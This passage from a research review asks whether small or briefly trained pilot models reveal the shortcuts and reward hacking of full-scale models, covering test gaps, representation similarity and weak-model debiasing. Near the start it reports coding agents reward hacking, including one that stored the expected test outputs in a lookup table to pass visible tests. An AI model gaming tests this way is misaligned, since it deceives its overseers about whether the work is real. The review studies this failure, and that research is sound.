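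The threshold, if there is one, also depends on the task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat in a different coding environment. Cheating rates there were lower on harder programming problems, where cheating was also more difficult.

### Stronger models with smaller gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report the opposite trend. They gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a small data-file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. Their measure of reward hacking is

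gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. The gap also depended on project length. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

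Some of the failures were cheating. One agent was asked to build a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The surrounding search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

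But such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped records could not find columns that another part had added. According to the paper, this was not deliberate hacking, but it still adds to the gap between visible and hidden test scores.

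### How both trends can be true

The two measures can move in opposite directions even for the same pair of models. In the following invented example, every program passes all the visible tests. A correct program passes all the hidden tests, a genuine but incomplete attempt passes half of them, and a deliberate exploit passes none.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 30% | 60% |
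| Honest but incomplete | 68% | 30% |
| Deliberate exploits | 2% | 10% |
| Average gap | 36 points | 25 points |

The large model cheats five times as often, but its gap is smaller because it writes more working programs. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack only if it failed the full tests almost completely, so their measure would leave out most of the incomplete programs.

The studies also differ in their training and tasks. Beigi and colleagues trained every model on the tests with loopholes, so each model had many chances to find the loopholes and was rewarded each time it did. SpecBench tested finished models without training them further. Its models came from several developers, so their differences in general ability reflect more than size.

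Larger models don't always do worse than smaller ones when trained on a faulty reward, though. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking decreased with size in models that take more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text. But a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9%, even with clean data and the better of two reward designs.

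The results may be mixed because larger models are better both at doing the task properly and at finding exploits. If the exploit takes skill to discover, as in the motorway simulation, small models may miss it and hacking can increase with size. If the exploit is easy and the task is hard to do properly, small models gain more from the exploit and larger models may rely on it less. A developer whose pilot model doesn't cheat could therefore show it a finished exploit and ask how it works, as Beigi and colleagues did. If the pilot model can't explain the exploit, the lack of cheating in the pilot is only weak evidence that the full run won't cheat.

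The effect of a fix can also change with model size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that fine-tune a model on its own generated labels, using models that already had particular faults. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs on 70-billion-parameter models, where it increased on average. However, the methods were better at suppressing reliance on spurious correlations in the 70-billion-parameter models than in the smaller ones. The larger models had only ten runs for each fault, but a developer who chose a method based on the smaller models' results could have made reward hacking worse in the larger ones.

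## What does a short training run reveal about a long one?

A pilot run can save compute by training for fewer steps or on less data, even if the model is as large as the planned one. Such a run is a good guide to which features the model will represent, but a poor guide to which ones it will end up relying on. Models usually learn easy features first. Whether they later come to rely more on harder ones depends on how long training continues and how many examples contradict the shortcut.

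### Learning a feature before using it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how the amount of pretraining text affects which features a language model uses. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, three for each amount. They also tested the public base version of RoBERTa, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

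They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In the training sentences, a surface rule and a grammatical rule both gave the right label. For example, every sentence in one class contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing", and no sentence in the other class had either property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties, so the rules gave conflicting labels. They built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features.

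The score is the correlation between the model's answers and those given by the grammatical rule. A model scores 1 if it always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0.6 if it follows the grammatical rule on 80% of the test sentences in each class.

The researchers also checked whether each model could learn each feature when no other feature predicted the label. Even models with very little pretraining could learn most of the features. Models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly only at recognising adjectives and at telling sentences like "Sue is eager to sleep" from ones like "Sue is likely to sleep". The main comparison left out any feature that a model had failed to learn.

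The models pretrained on up to a billion words could learn the grammatical features but mostly followed the surface rules. Only the public RoBERTa regularly followed the grammatical rules, and even it often used the surface ones. The preference also depended on the surface cue, as most models followed grammar rather than sentence length but strongly favoured title case over grammar.

In a variant called inoculation, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with conflict cases labelled by the grammatical rule. The table shows how many of these cases were needed before models began to favour the grammatical rule across the 20 tasks.

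| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Grammatical rule already won in some tasks with none |

In one task, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences to drop the shortcut, while the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. A developer who used a briefly pretrained pilot model to decide how many counterexamples to buy would therefore probably buy too many, wasting money but still removing the shortcut.

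The effect of the amount of data is clearest between 10 million and 1 billion words, because all the models in that range had 125 million parameters, while those pretrained on 1 million words had only 45 million. The public RoBERTa was a single model from another team, and its pretraining text also included news and other web pages. So the change in preference beyond a billion words could be partly due to the kind of text as well as the amount.

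### From texture to shape

Image models also change which features they rely on during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP model through 65 passes over its training data. They tested whether the model matched each of the cue-conflict pictures more closely to a caption naming its shape or to one naming its texture. The model's preference for texture peaked early and then gradually declined. Random noise in the pictures also reduced its accuracy by a larger proportion early in training than later.

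*Evolution of CLIP representations* finds the same shift from texture towards shape during training in several sizes of CLIP, although the models still relied on texture more than people do. A short pilot run would therefore exaggerate how much a fully trained CLIP model relies on texture. But a small model trained for longer could at least show the direction of the change.

### When the shortcut does not fade

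Longer training does not always weaken a shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a one-hidden-layer network whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value alone helps predict it. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in nearly all examples.

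One proof shows that a network learns the shortcut first and that its weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The core feature then stays weak, much as in gradient starvation. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut. The proof covers a wide range of network widths, so a narrow pilot and a wide full run could fail in the same way.

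When the exceptions are a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature. It still keeps the shortcut, in a separate group of units. The early phase of the analysis applies in both cases, so a pilot that stopped there could not show whether the network would later learn the core feature. If the developer already knows the shortcut, counting the exceptions in the training data would be more informative than such a pilot.

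The balance also depends on how the network is trained. In the coloured-digit experiments, where colour dominated first and digit shape later, Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images increased the networks' reliance on colour, while using smaller batches, so that each update averaged over fewer examples, reduced it. Their theory predicts that training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut and small batches favour the core feature, but it assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two. A pilot that uses smaller batches to fit on cheaper hardware could understate the full run's reliance on a shortcut.

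*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates two processes in shortcut learning: encoding the shortcut and forgetting the core feature. In the image networks it studied, earlier layers contributed more to encoding and later layers more to forgetting, but both processes were spread across layers. The contributions varied enough that the paper recommends deciding separately for each dataset and architecture which layers to freeze or train more slowly. A developer therefore cannot assume that freezing the layers that worked in a pilot will also work in a full model with a different architecture.

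### Networks of different widths agree early

A pilot run is often both smaller and shorter than the full run. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different widths after the same number of training steps. They used maximal update parameterisation to adjust the starting weights and learning rates for each width, so that wide networks would still learn new features. In the main experiments, the networks trained mostly on fresh examples rather than repeating a small dataset.

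Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had almost identical losses and similar internal features, and they gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test images and missing words. On an easy set of 5 million small images, networks with layers 128 channels wide stayed close to the widest ones for the whole run. To stay that close, networks needed a width of about 512 for four passes through ImageNet and about 4,000 for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia text.

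On the two harder tasks, narrower networks gradually fell behind, while wider ones kept up for longer. A pilot run with a narrow network can therefore be a good guide to the early part of a wide network's training, but not to the end.

Part of this gap is due to chance, because narrow networks vary more between seeds. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes that variation. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single narrow network has a loss of 3.5, the average of many narrow networks has a loss of 3.4, and a very wide network has a loss of 3.0. Then chance accounts for 0.1 of the gap and the bias for 0.4. In the experiments, the bias at narrow widths was much larger than the part due to chance, and a single wide network did better than an average of narrow ones.

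To explain the bias, they analysed a simplified network whose internal features stay fixed. The task splits into components that the network learns at different speeds, so the loss after training time *t* is

loss = Σ<sub>k</sub> *c*<sub>k</sub>² e<sup>−2λ<sub>k</sub>*t*</sup>

where *c*<sub>k</sub>² is the share of the task in component *k* and λ<sub>k</sub> is the speed at which the network learns it. The speeds were similar at all widths, but in narrower networks more of the task fell into the slow components.

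For example, suppose a task has a fast component, learned at speed 1, and a slow one, learned at speed 0.1. The slow component makes up 10% of the task for the wide network and 20% for the narrow one. At time 0.1, their losses are 0.835 and 0.851, only 2% apart. At time 5, they are 0.037 and 0.074, a twofold difference. Averaging narrow networks doesn't remove this gap, because they all tend to have more of the task in the slow component than the wide network does. For the same reason, repeating a narrow pilot with many seeds shows how much results vary by chance, but can still miss a feature that narrow networks are slow to learn.

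These experiments did not test shortcuts, and networks of different widths agreed less when they trained repeatedly on the same data. With 50,000 images, half of them wrongly labelled, some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wider ones. Fine-tuning on a small dataset such as Waterbirds also involves many passes over the same data, so widths may disagree there too. Vyas and colleagues caution that their result holds only when training time is the same at every width, but developers usually train larger models for longer.

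### A coding score that fell and recovered

A short run can even suggest the wrong direction of change. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions and tested whether its abilities in other areas improved. The table gives averages over three seeds. The maths test is a set of competition problems, and answer length is in tokens.

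| Training step | Coding | Maths | Following instructions | Length of coding answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 14.7% | 64.2% | 800 |
| 20 | 15.5% | 24.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
| 40 | 38.6% | 39.1% | 45.4% | 21,400 |
| 160 | 48.2% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 16,600 |
| 640 | 54.5% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

The model's coding score fell sharply by step 20 of maths training, but by step 640 it was 17 points higher than before training. Someone who stopped at step 20 could have concluded that learning maths had ruined the model's coding. The early fall was not due to chance, because the standard deviation between seeds at step 20 was only 0.6 points.

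Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first imitated the length of the worked solutions and only later learned the methods in them. Early in training, it wrote very long answers and kept trying unproductive approaches. Its later answers were shorter and more often correct. This resembles learning a surface feature before a deeper one, but the experiment had no conflict cases, so it didn't directly test for a shortcut.

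An early fall does not always reverse, either. When the model trained on lower-quality solutions, its coding score ended at 20.4%, far below where it started. Training on the long worked solutions also raised the share of harmful requests the model fully answered, from 20.0% before training to 53.7% at the end, and this rise did not reverse. The timing of a reversal can also vary. When the model trained on coding problems instead of maths, its coding score reached its lowest point at step 40. So a developer who sees a model get worse in a pilot run cannot tell from that alone whether more training would fix the problem.

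### A small model trained for long and a large one trained briefly

Ren and colleagues also trained smaller Qwen3 models on the same maths problems for the same number of steps. The next table shows these models' coding scores.

| Parameters | Before training | Lowest score | After 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| 4 billion | 20.6% | 14.5% | 24.4% |
| 8 billion | 29.1% | 22.7% | 31.0% |
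| 14 billion | 37.5% | 15.5% | 54.5% |

All four models got worse at first, but the smallest never returned to its starting score. In some ways, it still resembled the largest model (14 billion parameters) early in training. The smallest model's coding answers averaged 28,900 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, and on one maths problem it rechecked the same three numbers until it ran out of tokens. At step 40, the largest model also ran out of tokens on a geometry problem.

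But the small model differed from the large one in more than how fast it learned. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, its score rose from 22.0% to 33.7% over the full run, while the large model's score fell from 61.8% to 40.8% by step 20. When the two fully trained models predicted the text of the worked solutions, the large model had its biggest advantage on words such as "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach. This suggests that the small model had learned how to calculate but not when to try another approach.

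Longer training can sometimes make up for smaller size. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-base did nearly as well on the word-overlap conflict cases after six passes through the data as RoBERTa-large did after one. But Huang and colleagues' narrow networks kept losing rare features and still lacked them after ten times as many steps. Extra training can therefore replace extra size only if the small model can retain the feature. Even then, a similar overall score does not show that two models rely on the same features.

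### Choosing how to shorten a pilot

Some ways of shortening a run distort the result less than others. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 maths problems with one pass through 20,000, using the same number of steps and batch size. The smaller, repeated dataset gave a coding score of 51.7%, compared with 45.4% for the single pass. The full run, with eight passes through all 20,000 problems and larger batches, gave 55.1%. Cutting the data therefore gave a score closer to the full run's than cutting the number of passes did. However, cutting the data also removes counterexamples to a shortcut.

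If a short pilot represents a shortcut, a developer can reasonably expect the full run to represent it too, provided the training data are similar. Short pilots are therefore useful for listing shortcuts to investigate, and some methods use briefly trained helper models for this purpose. However, the full run may rely on a shortcut less heavily than the pilot did, and it may learn shortcuts that were absent from the pilot. In Marty and colleagues' experiments, for instance, networks began to use small watermarks only when they had more data.

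Checkpoints saved during a short pilot run can show whether a model is relying more or less on a shortcut, but the trend may reverse after the pilot ends. A developer who can run two pilots could train a small model for the full planned length and a full-sized model briefly. The small model may reveal reversals that happen late in training, and the full-sized model may reveal features that the small one cannot learn. Neither pilot would reveal a shortcut that only a large model learns, and only late in training.

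## Do networks of different sizes contain the same internal features?

If a pilot and a full run form the same features, a developer could search the pilot's internal activity for shortcuts before paying for the full run. The evidence supports a limited version of universality, the claim that different networks trained on similar data form similar features. Different networks tend to represent the same inputs as similar, and many common features recur across networks. But two networks with identical features can still rely on them to different degrees.

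### From edge detectors to a shared model of the world

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and tried to match their units one to one. They also matched groups of units, because a feature represented by one unit in one network may be spread over several in another. According to a summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), image networks reliably learned edge detectors in their early layers, but features closer to the meaning of a picture sometimes differed between networks. A forest background is much more complex than an edge, so this result gave little reason to expect that two networks would share such a shortcut.

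*Agent Embeddings* applied the same method to small networks that balance a pole. The networks that balanced it well had more similar features than those that balanced it badly, even though the good ones chose different actions.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks grow more alike as they become larger and more capable. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind their data. Among 78 vision models with different architectures, training methods and data, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another closely, while weak models varied more. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely when the researchers compared the two on Wikipedia pictures and captions.

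One proposed explanation for why networks learn similar representations is capacity. If a single best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, so separate training runs can all produce it. Small networks that can't express it may learn different substitutes. Another proposed explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ.

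Both explanations better support a resemblance between two large networks than between a small pilot and a large full run. They also apply best to features that are useful in many tasks. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays predicts the diagnosis in one dataset and is useless almost everywhere else. Two networks might both learn it because they trained on the same X-rays, but not because they were converging on the same model of the world. Narrow training can also reduce similarity. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet labels resembled language models less than the originals did.

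### Two ways to measure similarity

Networks of different widths have different numbers of units, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that uses every pair of inputs. For each network, it starts with a table of how similar the network's activity is on each pair, then subtracts the row and column averages. If *K* and *L* are the resulting tables for two networks, then

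CKA = (*K* · *L*) / √((*K* · *K*)(*L* · *L*))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each input, it takes the *k* inputs with the most similar activity in each network and counts how many are the same:

overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbours found in both networks / *k*)

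If *k* is 10 and the two networks share four neighbours per input on average, the overlap is 0.4.

Two networks can have a high CKA even when one lacks a feature that the other has. Suppose that a full run represents three independent features, which account for 10, 5 and 1 units of the variation in its activity, and that the pilot represents the first two just as strongly but lacks the third. The CKA between them is (100 + 25)/√(126 × 125), or 0.996, where the maximum is 1. A pilot could therefore lack a shortcut that accounts for little of the variation in the full run's activity without noticeably lowering the CKA between them.

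Hermann and Lampinen found that when they trained a network to report both an easy feature and a hard one, its internal activity was very similar to that of a network trained only on the easy one. Easy features also produced more consistent activity from one run to the next than hard ones did. High similarity between a pilot and a full run could therefore mainly reflect easy features that both have learned. Shortcuts are often easy to extract, so high similarity is encouraging for a developer who wants to find them, but it is weak evidence that both networks have learned the core feature.

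### What remains after correcting for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. Width matters because measuring many units on few inputs produces chance similarities. If the activity of two networks of width *d* were random noise, measured on *n* inputs, CKA would give a score of about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, the score would be about 0.11 for a width of 128 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096.

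Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher for the deeper pair by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that, for example, captions no longer matched their pictures. They then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. The score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed becomes the new zero point:

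corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and anything below the threshold counts as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this measure much less, since two unrelated networks of any width would share under 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. They conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only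 for the nearest-neighbour measure.

You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that this comparison mixed up two differences. CKA is global and depends on distances, while nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that appeared in both networks' trees. This agreement was above chance in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, so the convergence is not only local.

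Requiring the distances to match weakened the agreement at both scales. When a 20% difference in distance reduced a shared link to about a sixth of its weight, 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained. Under a stricter rule, where a 1% difference removed more than half the weight, less than 6% remained. Agreement also rose less steeply with model size as the rule became stricter.

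This distinction matters for shortcuts. Two networks might both represent the background, placing forest pictures near other forest pictures, but changing the forest to a lake could alter one network's activity far more than the other's. The size of that change can determine which feature a classifier follows. The ranking of features by strength may be more stable than exact distances, since probe rankings transferred almost perfectly between language models in the Redwood study. A pilot and a full run should also agree more than a vision model and a language model do, because they would normally train on the same kind of data.

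### Wide and deep networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in width, depth and seed. They compared the networks layer by layer using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity, so the problem with width should affect their results less.

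Much of the representation was similar. In small networks, corresponding layers matched across seeds. Layers in wide networks also matched layers at the same relative depth in deep networks, such as halfway through each. This fits the later finding that networks of different widths have similar features early in training.

The largest networks, however, developed what the paper calls a block structure, a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical activity. A single direction accounts for most of the variation in these layers, and each layer passes it on to the next. Block structure appeared with every seed, but the representation inside it differed between seeds. Neither a small pilot nor a second full run with a different seed could have matched the representation inside a full run's block structure.

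The mismatch may matter less than it seems. Removing some layers from the block had little effect on accuracy, and probes for the correct class improved little from one layer of the block to the next. Also, when one direction dominates, CKA mostly measures that direction, so networks with a low score could still share weaker features.

Block structure depends on a network's size relative to its training set, and narrower networks developed it when trained on less data. Training a full-sized network on a small sample could therefore create a block structure that the full run will not have. Shrinking the network along with the data might avoid this.

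Networks with the same average accuracy also made different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 deep networks and 100 wide ones that were equally accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on individual pictures differed much more between these two groups than between two groups of the same architecture. On ImageNet, accuracy differed by a small but statistically significant amount in 419 of the 1,000 classes. Wide networks were right on 74.9% of buildings and landscapes and deep ones on 74.6%. For consumer goods, wide networks were right on 72.1% and deep ones on 72.4%. Enlarging a network raised its accuracy on many pictures but lowered it on some. If those pictures include conflict cases, a pilot with similar features could still be misleading about where the full run will fail.

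### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

A similarity score doesn't identify the features that two networks share. Looking at single units doesn't help much either, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, as Dreyer and colleagues did to break CLIP's activity into components. The autoencoder's encoder converts the activity into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activity:

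activity ≈ *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + *z*₃**a**₃ + …

Each **a** is a direction that stands for one feature, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is present. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Because only a few features can be active at once, many correspond to something recognisable, such as percent signs. A developer could look through a pilot's dictionary for suspicious cues without guessing them in advance.

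But the dictionary depends on chance as well as on the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with the same text but different random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Only 30% of the features were shared. Many of the others were also easy to interpret, so any one dictionary leaves out recognisable features.

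Both autoencoders were trained on the same model, so the 30% overlap measures how reliable the tool is. A developer who found a 30% overlap between the dictionaries of a pilot and a full run therefore could not conclude that the two models had different features. The developer also could not assume that the pilot hadn't learned a cue just because its dictionary lacked it, since a second dictionary trained on the same pilot might include it.

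The overlap also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older design. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They compared each dictionary with one trained on activity from 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, the share of features that matched under the strict test rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens could rebuild the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million.

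Two dictionaries can do equally well with different features if they divide the same activity in different ways. Gleb Gerasimov and others (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that change with the seed carry little of the signal and form groups that span much the same space each time. Some of the differences between dictionaries are therefore in how they describe the activity, rather than in what information it contains.

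### Common features recur

Common features seem to be more stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its activity from a fixed set of features, with only a few active for any one input. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. They tested the theory on two models that convert text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries of equal size trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

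The 70% figure is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, only 2% of the largest dictionary, so a small set of common features can be stable even if many more features are unstable. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, more common features were more likely to recur, so a dictionary is more likely to include a shortcut that appears throughout the data than one that appears in a few examples. But they varied the size of the dictionary, not the model, so their results do not show that a small model has the same common features as a large one.

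In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary to compare four language models directly. The models came from different developers and had about 1 billion parameters each. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same numbered list of features. The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate dictionaries did.

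This training method encourages the models to share features, so some of the agreement comes from the method itself. A stronger test is to keep the dictionary of features fixed and add a new model, training only an encoder and decoder for it. The dictionary fitted Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after the researchers had trained it, as well as a dictionary trained for that model alone. On six features that the researchers examined closely, the added models responded to much the same passages as the original four.

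However, the models used these features in only partly similar ways. A description of a feature based on one model usually fitted the others, but scores for the feature's effect on a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. The four models were also all about the same size, and Ognev and colleagues did not test whether the dictionary would work for much larger models.

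### From shared features to shared shortcuts

Two networks can have the same features and still differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues raised their Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy by 18 points by retraining only its last layer. The earlier layers did not change, so CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap between the two versions would be exactly 1 at each of them. Finding a feature in a pilot therefore cannot show that the full run will use it.

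A developer can also use last-layer retraining to find out why a pilot fails. If retraining on balanced images greatly improves accuracy on the worst group, the pilot had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. If retraining barely helps, the earlier layers may not represent the core feature well enough. This test requires images in which the shortcut fails, so the developer must already know what the shortcut is.

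Training can make the core feature harder to recover. Hermann and Lampinen found that training a network on one feature made unrelated features harder to recover than in an untrained network, though probes still recovered them better than chance. Even when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training made shape harder to recover from some layers of one network. A developer judging whether a pilot has learned a feature should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an untrained network, as well as with chance.

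*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measures how much of the damage comes from losing the core feature. In the simplest case, the researchers train one network on data with a shortcut and another on clean data. They then keep the early layers of the first network and retrain its final classifier on clean data. The extra error from the shortcut splits into two parts:

shortcut error − clean error = (shortcut error − retrained error) + (retrained error − clean error)

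Suppose, as a made-up example, that the error on clean test images is 25% for the shortcut network, 10% for the same network after retraining, and 5% for the clean network. The shortcut network's error is then 20 points higher than the clean network's. The 15 points that retraining removes come from how the classifier used the features, and the other 5 come from core features that the early layers had lost.

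Among the fine-tuned networks tested, the frequency of the shortcut in the training data and the choice of training algorithm explained 62.3% of the variation in where the core feature was lost. A pilot run that changed either one could therefore lose the core feature in different layers from the full run.

A developer who finds a possible shortcut in a pilot model's features still needs to change that cue in test inputs and see whether the model's answers change. Even if they don't, the cue should remain a listed risk for the full run, because changing only the last layer can make a network rely on a feature it already represents.

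## Can a deliberately weak model expose the shortcuts of a stronger one?

Several methods for removing shortcuts first train a deliberately weak model, which is either much smaller than the final model or trained only briefly, in the hope that it will learn little besides shortcuts. The final model then trains with more emphasis on the examples that the weak model gets wrong. If the two models relied on different shortcuts, this would emphasize the wrong examples and help little. The results of these methods are therefore indirect evidence on whether weak and strong models share shortcuts.

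### Training BERT on TinyBERT's mistakes

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters, to correct the 110-million-parameter BERT-base. They trained TinyBERT on MNLI in the ordinary way and froze it. Then they trained BERT on the same data, but calculated the loss from both models' probabilities multiplied together and rescaled to add up to 1:

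combined probability of a label ∝ TinyBERT's probability × BERT's probability

Only BERT's weights change during this second stage, and BERT answers alone at test time. This arrangement is called a product of experts.

Suppose BERT initially gives each of the three labels a probability of one-third, and TinyBERT gives 90% to "implies" because the two sentences share their words. If "implies" is correct, the combined probability of the correct label is already 90%, so BERT learns little from the example. If the correct label is "neutral", to which TinyBERT gave 5%, the combined probability is 5%, and training pushes BERT toward the correct label 9.5 times as strongly. BERT has to make "neutral" 18 times as probable as "implies" before the two labels are equally probable in the combined prediction.

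The researchers also sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. It had predicted a contradiction in 46% of them, almost always when the second sentence contained a negation word, and "implies" in another 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. Other researchers had already found both shortcuts in MNLI. TinyBERT also seemed to treat negative words such as "dull" and "boring" as signs of a contradiction, so a weak model's confident mistakes can suggest new cues to investigate.

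The next table shows average accuracy over six runs on ordinary MNLI examples and on the two halves of HANS, a test for word-overlap shortcuts.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT-base, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

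Accuracy on the conflict cases rose by 30 points, far more than the standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. But part of this gain came from BERT answering "implies" less often, which lowered its accuracy by 17 points on the cases where the shortcut was right. Across both halves of HANS, accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. TinyBERT and BERT evidently share the word-overlap shortcuts, although TinyBERT relies on them much more heavily.

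### When the weak model is not weak enough

Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with weak models of up to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, BERT did better on the conflict cases and worse on ordinary examples. With the largest weak model, BERT scored 97% on the conflict cases, but 3% on the HANS cases where the shortcut was right and 28% on MNLI, where guessing would give 33%. BERT had learned to contradict the weak model, and its average over the two halves of HANS was 50%, no better than guessing.

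Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, ran into the same problem. When they froze a weak model before training the main one, the results were always poor and sometimes close to chance, probably because their weak models had learned far more than the shortcut. They therefore trained both models together, with the loss

loss of the combined answer + 0.2 × loss of the weak model's own answer

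The second term rewards the weak model for handling whatever simple patterns it can, which leaves the harder ones to the main model. Another constraint discourages the two models from using the same information.

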